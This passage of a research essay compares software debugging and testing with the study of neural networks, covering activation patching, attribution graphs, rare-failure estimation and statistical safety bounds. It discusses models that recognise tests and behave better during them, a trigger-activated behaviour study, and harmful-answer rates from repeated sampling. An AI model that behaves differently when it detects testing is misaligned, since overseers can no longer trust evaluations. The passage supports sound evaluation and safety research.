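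Belrose is right that continual learning doesn't prevent exact reruns. Engineers can still save and restore weights that change, and DeepSeek's deterministic backward pass suggests that they can make the learning steps repeatable too. If they save the weights regularly, they can restore the system as it was just before a failure and study it. But a saved copy helps only with the version it captures. Byrnes argues that tests before release may not apply to what the system becomes after a year of work, and rerunning the tested version can't settle whether they do. Belrose's experiments would provide evidence if the test environments resembled the system's later jobs, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what those jobs will be.

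### Agents in a changing world

Today's agents raise a similar problem even when their weights stay fixed. Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The agent searches a website, reads the user's saved preferences, queries a second agent about baggage rules, and pays. If an engineer reruns the agent the next day with the same prompt and seed on a deterministic server, the fares will have changed, and so will the model's input. The server guarantees identical outputs only for identical inputs, so the rerun may not reproduce the original run.

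To repeat the run exactly, the engineer has to save every web page, tool result, stored note and message that reached the model. Programmers need the same kind of log to replay a conventional program. The log is enough to show what the model did at each step, but it is less useful for experiments. If the engineer changes the request to "the cheapest direct flight", the agent may open a page that isn't in the log. The engineer then needs a simulated website, and the results apply to the real one only if the simulation is realistic enough.

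Restoring the agent also doesn't undo what it has done. An engineer can return the model and its notes to the moment before the payment, but the airline has still sold the seat, and a second run would buy another. Engineers have to experiment on actions like this in a copy of the environment or with the payment step disconnected, and an agent might notice either change.

Running several agents together brings back the timing faults of conventional software. Zhang and colleagues warn that variation in one model can spread through a group of agents and make faults hard to trace. Deterministic servers remove that source of variation, but the time each answer takes can still vary. If two agents edit the same file, the result can depend on which one finishes first, even if each produces the same text every time.

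## Changing activations to find causes

Reproducing a failure shows an engineer what went wrong but not why. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller (2003) defines the cause of a failure as the smallest difference between the run that failed and the most similar run that did not. Watching a program can suggest a cause, but confirming it requires changing the suspected cause and checking whether the failure disappears. Such experiments are easy in a neural network because a researcher can overwrite any activation partway through a run and let the rest of the calculation continue.

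### What a recording shows

Record-and-replay tools let programmers repeat a run exactly. They log inputs such as keystrokes and file contents, as well as the moments when one task interrupted another. During the replay, they feed the program the same data at the same points.

rr, a free tool that began at Mozilla, does this for Linux programs such as Firefox. Suppose a web page looks wrong, and a programmer finds that one element has an incorrect width of 12,000. They can run the recording backwards until that number changes, which takes them to the line of code that set it. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, report that programs that do little in parallel take less than twice as long as usual under rr. Highly parallel programs slow down much more, because rr runs only one thread at a time, and some timing faults never appear in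 a recording for the same reason. rr also blocks direct access to the GPU, so it can't record a language model running on one.

A recording shows what happened, but not what would have happened if some value had been different. According to Microsoft's *What is Time Travel Debugging?*, users of a similar tool for Windows can read the program's memory during playback but can't write to it. As with a logged agent, a changed run may need something that isn't in the log. *Replay Debugging* (Honarmand and Torrellas, 2014) presents a tool that lets programmers add code to inspect the program, provided the code doesn't alter the program's state. An earlier system, DORA, allowed alterations but couldn't guarantee an exact replay after them.

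### Swapping values between two runs of a program

A programmer can only try out a different value while the program is running. Zeller (2002) automated such experiments in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* by copying values from a failing run into a passing one. The main test case was a version of the C compiler GCC that crashed on one short program.

Zeller first used a method called delta debugging to find the part of that program that caused the crash. The method repeatedly removes or restores parts of the input and reruns the compiler, narrowing the difference between a version that crashes the compiler and one that doesn't. After 21 tests, which took about two seconds, the only difference left was the characters "+1.0".

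Zeller's tool then paused both compilations at the same point, about halfway through, and compared their memory. Of some 43,000 values, 871 differed. The tool copied half of these into the passing run and let it continue, but the mixture made no sense and the compiler stopped with an error message. Copying the other half gave no useful result either. The tool then tried smaller groups and, after 44 tests, found a single difference that caused the crash, an extra node representing an addition. At a later point, just before the crash, it needed only 15 tests to narrow 1,224 differences to one, a pointer that made a branch of a tree lead back to itself and sent the compiler into endless recursion.

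Zeller calls such a sequence a cause-effect chain. The "+1.0" led to the addition node, the node led to the loop, and the loop led to the crash. But a cause isn't necessarily a fault, and without a formal specification, as Zeller wrote a year later, "there are no errors, only surprises". A person had to judge that the addition node was correct, since the input did contain an addition, and that the loop was wrong, since a tree should never contain one. That judgement narrowed the search to seven lines of code that rewrote (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. The code used the same piece of memory for both copies of c, and the fix was to make a real second copy.

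Software therefore has an equivalent of swapping activations, and had it 18 years before Vig and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2020. But it is awkward to use. Copying a pointer by itself crashes the compiler at once, because an address from one run usually doesn't point to the same data in another. The tool has to map all the data that each pointer leads to and rebuild it in the other run. It can compare two runs only where both have reached the same line through the same chain of function calls.

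A swap can succeed and still mislead. Sumner and Zhang (2013), in *Comparative Causality*, give an example much like this one:

if y > 1 and z < 6, set y to 5
otherwise, add 1 to y
print y

The program prints 2 when y = 1 and z = 3, and it prints 3 when y = 2 and z = 6. If a tool copies only y from the second run into the first, y is 2 and z is 3, so the program takes a branch that neither run took and prints 5. Mixtures like this affected 11 of the 15 real bugs that Sumner and Zhang studied. They avoid this problem by letting a mixed run take only branches that one of the original runs took. With this restriction and a better choice of which values to try, their tool found 11 of the 15 root causes, in about two and a half minutes per bug. The older method found four and took about 14 minutes.

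### Patching one activation

Activation patching applies the same idea to a network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ask how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model holds the information about the landmark, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
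2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved value from the clean run, and see how far the answer moves back towards "Rome".

A common measure uses the tokens' scores, or logits. Let d be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The share of the difference that the patch restores is

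R = (d in the patched run − d in the corrupted run) / (d in the clean run − d in the corrupted run)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Patched | 12 | 13 | −1 |

The share is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restored half of the difference. A share of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 would mean it restored the whole difference.

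The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre reveals parts that respond differently to the two landmarks, but not parts that do the same job for both, such as one that detects that the answer should be a place. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt would instead show where the model represents which language the prompt is in. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies this method to multiple-choice questions. One set of corrupted prompts changes the letter attached to the right answer and another changes the answer's content, so the experiments can separate choosing an answer from attaching it to its letter.

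Patching is much easier in a network than in a program. Because activations occupy the same places in every run and contain no addresses, the values from one run fit into any other. The researcher has no lines of code to align, but does have to decide which words in the two prompts correspond. A patched run also always finishes, so a computer can work through thousands of swaps unattended. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer (components that move information between positions in the text), patching each head separately at each position of a five-token prompt takes 5,120 runs.

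Gradients make even this unnecessary for a first look. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every swap at once:

estimated effect = gradient × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It can be poor when the two activations are far apart, so researchers use it to pick candidates and then check those by actually swapping the activations. Zeller had to narrow down 871 differences by trial and error because GCC has no gradient.

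But the uniform structure removes a safeguard. When Zeller's tool gave GCC an impossible mixture of values, the compiler often stopped, and the tool set that test aside as unresolved. A network given an impossible mixture still produces an answer, and the formula still produces a score.

### Enough to restore the answer, or needed to keep it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces was necessary to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these experiments can give quite different results. Suppose two components, A and B, supply information to the part of the network that produces the answer.

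| How the network uses A and B | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both to be right | No effect, because B is still wrong | The answer breaks |
| It needs only one to be right | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still right |

A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could conclude that A doesn't matter. The same mistake is possible with a program that has two redundant checks, because disabling either one alone changes nothing.

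A component can also be sufficient just because it comes late. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron activates when both words are present. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because its clean value already includes what the head contributed, so the neuron gets a high score even though the model also needed the head. If the corrupted prompt has also replaced "Peace", restoring the head alone has no effect.

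### Testing a whole explanation

Patching one activation at a time suggests which parts of a network matter, but not how they work together. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe a way to test a complete explanation. The researcher writes the explanation as a small program and matches each of its variables to a place in the network. If the explanation is right, replacing a variable's value with its value from another run should affect the program's output in the same way that swapping the matching activations affects the network's. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention.

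Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone thinks it first calculates S = a + b, holds S in a particular group of activations, and then calculates S + c. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 7), then copy the group's values from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the group holds b + c instead, the output will be 1 + 12 = 13. Ordinary testing wouldn't distinguish these two networks, since both add correctly on every input.

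If the program predicts the result of every such swap, it is a causal abstraction of the network: it leaves out detail but describes the causes correctly. Geiger and colleagues tested for this in networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT shared part of the causal structure of a logical account of the task, while a simpler network showed no sign of that structure.

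This goes further than Zeller's method, which explains a single failure. But the result depends on how freely the researcher may choose the matching. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they achieved 100 percent agreement between an algorithm and language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. The matching was performing the computation that was supposed to be found in the network. A good score is therefore evidence only if the matching is simple, and nobody has established how simple it must be.

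### How patching misleads

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". This is true in a narrow sense for a deterministic run, because if only one activation is changed, that change must have caused any difference in the output. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) treats a positive result only as evidence that the activation contributes in one set-up, rather than as a full explanation of how the model works.

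Patches with different effects can get the same score. In the invented example, the patch raised "Rome" from 9 to 12 and lowered "Paris" from 15 to 13. A patch that simply damaged the model might leave "Rome" at 9 and lower "Paris" to 10. That also gives d = −1 and a restored share of 0.5, even though the patch restored nothing about Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits separately. Probabilities can mislead in a different way. Raising a logit by 2 can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so the same contribution can look trivial in one run and decisive in another.

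Networks can also compensate for damage through backup heads, which do little in normal runs but take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 10 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 3, so a researcher would underestimate the head's contribution. Some other heads consistently make the answer worse. An explanation that leaves these out can appear to account for all of the model's performance, or even more, while missing half of the parts that help.

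Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a subtler error in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Networks spread features over many neurons, so researchers often swap only one weighted combination of activations, called a direction. This combination may include one activation that varies with the input but has no effect, and another that has an effect but normally stays constant.

A small invented network shows how this goes wrong. It has three activations, a, b and c, and outputs c + 2b. For French text, a and c are both 1, and for English text, both are −1. In both languages b is 0, so c alone determines the output, which is 1 for French and −1 for English. Suppose a researcher thinks that a + b represents the language. In a French run, they set a + b to its English value, −1, and leave a − b at 1. This makes a = 0 and b = −1, so the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, the same as for English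 text. The experiment seems to confirm that a + b represents the language, but a has no effect on the output, and b is never −1 on real text. Copying both a and b from an English run would have exposed the mistake, because the output would have stayed at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also reject some good explanations. They also argued that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Both sides could still agree on a practical check: comparing the patched activations with those the network produces on ordinary inputs.

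Patching does not reliably show where to edit a model to repair it. Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to trace facts, such as which city a landmark is in, to certain middle layers of a language model, and then changed the facts by editing weights there. The model therefore seemed to store the facts in those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared the tracing and editing results fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), and found that edits often worked just as well in layers where tracing had found little. In the most favourable comparison, the tracing results explained only about 3 percent of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer alone explained.

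The GCC case shows that in software, too, the cause of a failure can differ from a good place to repair it. Removing "+1.0" stopped the crash but did not fix the compiler. Zeller could find the right place because a person knew that the compiler's tree should not contain loops. A researcher who traces a wrong answer through a language model usually has no such rule for deciding which activation went wrong first.

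### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model produces an answer. It first uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace part of each layer with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, it adds a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the output stays the same. It then holds each attention head's pattern fixed, which makes the influence of one feature on another simple enough to calculate directly. The result is an attribution graph, which shows the features and the strength of the links between them. Researchers remove the weak links to make the graph readable.

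Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph of these features is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to produce California's capital.

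But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs showed only part of what the model did. Because the method holds attention fixed, they could not explain why a head attended to one word and not another. In a smaller research model, the best set of replacement features, used without corrections, produced the same next token as the original model only about half the time. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of such circuits, of which researchers had found a small number by hand.

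### Building an activation from a theory

A copied activation contains everything the model had computed at that point, including things that nobody has identified. If patching it in restores the answer, that shows where the information is, but not how the model represents it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) instead constructs patches from the theory that a model represents text as a set of "fillers", such as particular words, bound to "roles", such as places in a structure. These patches restored the behaviour of OLMo-2-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model, almost exactly as well as copied ones did, across its layers and at 14 positions in the prompt. This is some of the best causal evidence of 2026, because patches built from a wrong account of what matters in the activations would probably have failed. It supports the theory for the kinds of prompt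 tested, but does not show how later layers use the information.

Other results from 2026 suggest that many behaviours have no single cause. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) tested groups of activations in Mamba, a type of language model that isn't a transformer. The best groups scored 0.72 for necessity but only 0.58 for sufficiency, and none was enough by itself. Zeller had expected delta debugging to struggle with numerical programs, because a large part of their state can determine the outcome. A neural network is a numerical program, so although activations are easy to swap, a few swaps may not explain a failure.

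*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets four conditions for claims about a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, removing the circuit should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it, and the results should hold on new examples. Few published explanations of large models meet all four. Cammarata and colleagues did show that the replacement condition can be met for small parts of a network, by splicing a hand-built replacement into an image classifier.

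*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is the work closest to a safety investigation. It studies a model that switches from English to French when it meets a particular sequence of words. The clean run contains this trigger, and the corrupted run replaces it with random noise, so the model continues in English. Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one component at a time, shows which components carry the signal to switch. But the experiment depends on knowing the trigger. Activation patching, like Zeller's method, needs one run that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, so an investigator who has never seen the model switch to French has no clean run to copy from.

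## Statistical testing of behaviour

Engineers can estimate how often a system might fail, even if they have never seen it fail, by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. This works for both conventional programs and neural networks, but networks are unusually easy to run millions of times.

### The rule of three

A statistical guarantee has the form "on inputs drawn from distribution D, the system fails with probability at most p, at 95 percent confidence". D is a rule for choosing inputs, such as taking a random sample of last month's questions. The 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure probability were above p, the test would produce a result as good as the one observed less than 5 percent of the time.

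Suppose every input in a test passes. If each has an independent probability p of causing a failure, the probability that n inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

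A model that gets through a million trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in a million. At a billion queries a day, that would be about 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean trials, equal to three days of user queries. If one of the million trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 in a million.

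The limit depends only on the number of trials, so a network with a trillion weights needs no more trials than one with a thousand, whereas the computation needed for a proof can grow explosively with network size. However, the guarantee covers only the average over D, and a network that satisfies it could still fail every time on some rare input. The guarantee also covers only the version tested, so if the developers retrain the model to fix a failure, they have to start the trials again, as programmers do after changing their code.

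### What this meant for software

Software engineers reached the limits of statistical testing decades ago. Some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993) to ask, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, whether anyone could show that software met it. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running in parallel.

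Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also rejected two alternatives. One was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, which still takes far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write the same program and compare the results. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 10,000, independently, they will both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But different teams may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish independence at such low rates, because testing the pair takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

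Neither argument implies that the software is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini thought that the obstacle was more often showing that a program is reliable enough than making it so. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". The method is still useful at those levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard that doesn't require it.

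### What is different about networks

A language model answers a question in seconds, whereas testing flight software over an hour of flight takes an hour unless engineers can simulate the flight faster. If the model keeps no memory between conversations, each new conversation also starts from the same state, and the whole history is in the prompt. Testers of a program that keeps state may have to reproduce a long history of use.

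This makes very large tests practical. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated more than 15 million answers from five models for one part of an academic study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Wu and Hilton (2024) ran some very small language models about 100 billion times in total to get reliable reference figures for *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

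A programmer can also call a sorting function billions of times, so networks have this advantage mainly over large programs that keep state. The advantage shrinks when the network is part of an agent, because each trial is then a whole task. If a task takes eight hours, a million trials would take a thousand copies running in parallel most of a year. If agents keep notes from one task to the next, their behaviour can also depend on a long history, as it does in programs that keep state.

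Tests of a neural network can also show how close it came to failing. When a conventional program passes a test, the result rarely shows this, although there are exceptions, such as when the program runs short of memory. With a language model, a tester can calculate the probability of a particular bad answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if the model gave a good answer.

### Failures that one answer does not show

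Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and gave them to each model without trying to bypass its safety training. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely token. They then sampled 10,000 random answers to each request and used a separate model to classify which were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, likeliest tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
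|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest the judge was more accurate than that, at least on those models' answers. A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these failures and made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe.

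*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. The method looks at how the probability of a bad answer to the most dangerous query grows with the number of queries. In the following example, q is that probability and the numbers are invented.

| Number of queries | −ln q | q |
|---|---|---|
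| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |

The first two rows are measurements. Since −ln q halved when the number of queries grew tenfold, the forecast assumes that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. Jones and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to the ten most dangerous queries in each test. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect the pattern, but doesn't guarantee it.

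The method was tested on Anthropic's models with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one in 86 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent across all test sizes. The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72 percent of the time.

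Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled real answers, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether some query would succeed more than half the time. A forecast that is often right to within a factor of ten would help a company decide where to look for problems, but it is weaker evidence than a bound from the rule of three, which doesn't depend on the shape of any curve.

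Jones and colleagues also point out that overall risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63 percent.

### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

Access to the weights lets a tester find rare failures faster. Angell and colleagues changed each model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from the altered copy. They corrected for the alteration by counting each harmful answer x as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, where p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer and q(x) is the altered copy's. This is an old statistical method called importance sampling.

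Suppose a model has only one bad answer, which it gives once in 10,000 samples, and the altered copy gives it once in ten. A thousand samples from the copy will contain about 100 bad answers. Each counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a failure, so the total is 0.1 failures in 1,000 samples, or one in 10,000. A thousand samples from the original would probably contain no bad answers.

Real models can fail in many ways, and the copy may make some of them more likely and others less. If it rarely produces one kind of harmful answer, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the copy close to the original, for example by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. That reduction is useful, but by the rule of three, showing that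 a failure rate is below one in a billion rather than one in a million takes a thousand times as many trials.

### Estimating without seeing a failure

Sampling an altered copy works only if the copy fails. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of failures that nobody can produce. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, which is far too low to measure by sampling. But a few million samples are enough to estimate the probability of each condition, and multiplying the three estimates gives the probability of the catastrophe.

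Wu and Hilton, who worked at the center, tried a simple version of this idea on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and a "failure" occurred when the model ranked a chosen token as the most likely next one. The true probability of failure was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have found no failures. One method split every recorded final activation into two parts and combined each first part with each second part. This produced 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 recorded ones, and the method estimated the probability of failure as the share of these that produced the chosen token.

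The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which used gradients to find inputs that produced the token. It also assumes the two parts are independent. If Neyman's three conditions always occurred together, the true probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million and the estimate too low by a factor of a trillion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, in practice, the assumption mostly made Wu and Hilton's method overestimate the rarest events.

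Parulekar and Liu proposed reaching a rare event in stages. From a large set of activations, their method keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth survive each stage and it takes nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method did better than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer overestimates.

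*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no samples. It starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, the spread and some finer features of the distribution. This resembles bound propagation, but it tracks how likely different values are instead of how extreme they can be. On small networks, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary runs.

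Those networks were untrained and had random weights. The method has good guarantees only for such networks, and Wu and colleagues expect that extending it to trained ones will require information about how training changed the weights. The center hopes eventually to train models until their estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small, as it explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. No comparable method exists for programs in general, so the method could become an advantage of networks. However, nobody has shown that it works on a model that people use.

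### Bounds and certificates

All these estimates can be too low. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the true failure probability for a single prompt. If a model begins its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 times, and says something forbidden in a fifth of those cases, at least one answer in 5,000 is bad. The method explores the most suspicious beginnings first and adds up the probabilities of the bad answers it finds. Unexplored answers could only raise the total.

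For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B, the new method gave a lower limit of about one in 2.4 million on the probability of failure. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 70 short answers, found no failures and gave an upper limit of about one in 19. A longer test could have reduced that upper limit. The new method improves only the lower limit, which can prove that a model is unsafe. To show that a model is safe, testers need a low upper limit, which they still have to get by counting failures in ordinary samples.

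Other researchers certify a model's behaviour over whole distributions of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying exactly how to generate the prompts. To test long conversations, the tester can link related questions in a network, and the program follows random paths through it, asking one question at each stop. The program then counts the acceptable answers and calculates bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer.

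With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the image-and-text model Qwen-VL gave unsafe driving advice at least 90 percent of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also found, at 95 percent confidence, that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it. Failure rates this high take few trials to establish. Certifying that a model fails less than once in a million times would still take three million clean trials. The main benefit of Lumos is that it lets other people read and criticise D. They may well object that people don't talk by following a random path through a list of questions.

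### When use changes

A guarantee for D applies to real use only if D matches the operational distribution, the mix of inputs that the system receives in practice. Suppose a chatbot answers 1 in 1,000 questions about drug interactions incorrectly and never fails on anything else. If such questions make up 0.1 percent of its use, it fails on one question in a million. If a pharmacy chain then adopts it and the share of drug-interaction questions rises to 5 percent, it fails on 50 in a million, although the model is unchanged.

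Testers can recalculate the overall failure rate for a new mix of questions if they have tested each kind enough. But a million trials drawn from the old mix would contain only about 1,000 questions about drug interactions. Even if all of them passed, the failure rate on those questions could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three.

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or from a small trial release. They acknowledge that people may use a more capable model for new purposes, and they didn't test their forecasts on a changed mix of queries. Tests of conventional programs have the same weakness, but it may be worse for language models because small changes in wording can matter so much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia,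 the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

Attackers choose their inputs instead of drawing them from D. Ordinary video practically never triggers the FFmpeg flaw, but an attacker can trigger it every time. Someone attacking a language model can also keep repeating a request. If each answer has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, 30,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Security against attackers depends on how much work it takes to find a failure, which a failure rate over ordinary queries doesn't measure.

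### Many copies of one model

Failures can happen all at once rather than at a steady rate of up to 3,000 a day, because every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. If a news story leads a million people to ask the same question, and the model tends to get it wrong, most of a year's failures could happen in an afternoon. Conventional software can fail this way too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

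Checking one model's answers with another helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each model fails on one question in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one question in a million, but if a tenth of the first model's failures are shared by the second, both fail on one in 10,000. Models trained on much the same text may well share mistakes. Testers can measure a large overlap, but Butler and Finelli's objection still applies when joint failures are extremely rare.

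The tests can be less independent than they look. If someone makes a million prompts by filling in 1,000 templates, and the model's success depends mostly on the template, the result is closer to 1,000 trials than to a million. The upper bound on the failure rate from the rule of three would then be 3 in 1,000.

### Models that recognise tests

A model might behave better when an input looks like a test. Suppose it never fails on tests it recognises, fails with probability r on everything else, and recognises a share a of the tests. The failure rate in testing is then

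(1 − a) × r

A million trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in testing is at most about 3 in a million. If the model recognises 99.9 percent of the tests and never fails those, its failure rate in use could be as high as 3 in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, that would allow 3 million failures instead of 3,000. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows what share of them the model recognises.

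Studies of recent models have found that the best can tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though far from perfectly. In some safety tests, models have written in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, at rates that vary widely with the model and the test. Such remarks are an unreliable measure of whether a model recognises a test, since it may recognise one without mentioning it, or suspect one during real use. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does.

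Conventional software can also detect tests. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. A network could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

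Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, and estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. Some inputs from this distribution would resemble real use, so the model couldn't rely on every test input looking like a test. But such inputs might be so rare that ordinary sampling would never draw one, so testers would need a method that can estimate extremely small probabilities. Wu and Hilton's methods did this only for single tokens in networks of up to four layers.

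## Whether tools and findings carry over between models

Companies replace their models every few months, and a test, proof or explanation of the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one, which may have been trained from new random weights. Each release of Linux, by contrast, keeps most of the previous release's code, so most of what developers know about the previous release stays true.

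People who call networks uniform could mean that software, methods or findings carry over between models. Suppose a team has trained a probe that detects false statements in one language model. The software that recorded the activations may also run on a second model. The method may work there too, if the team trains a new probe on the second model's activations. The finding itself may also carry over, in which case the original probe would work in the second model after a simple conversion.

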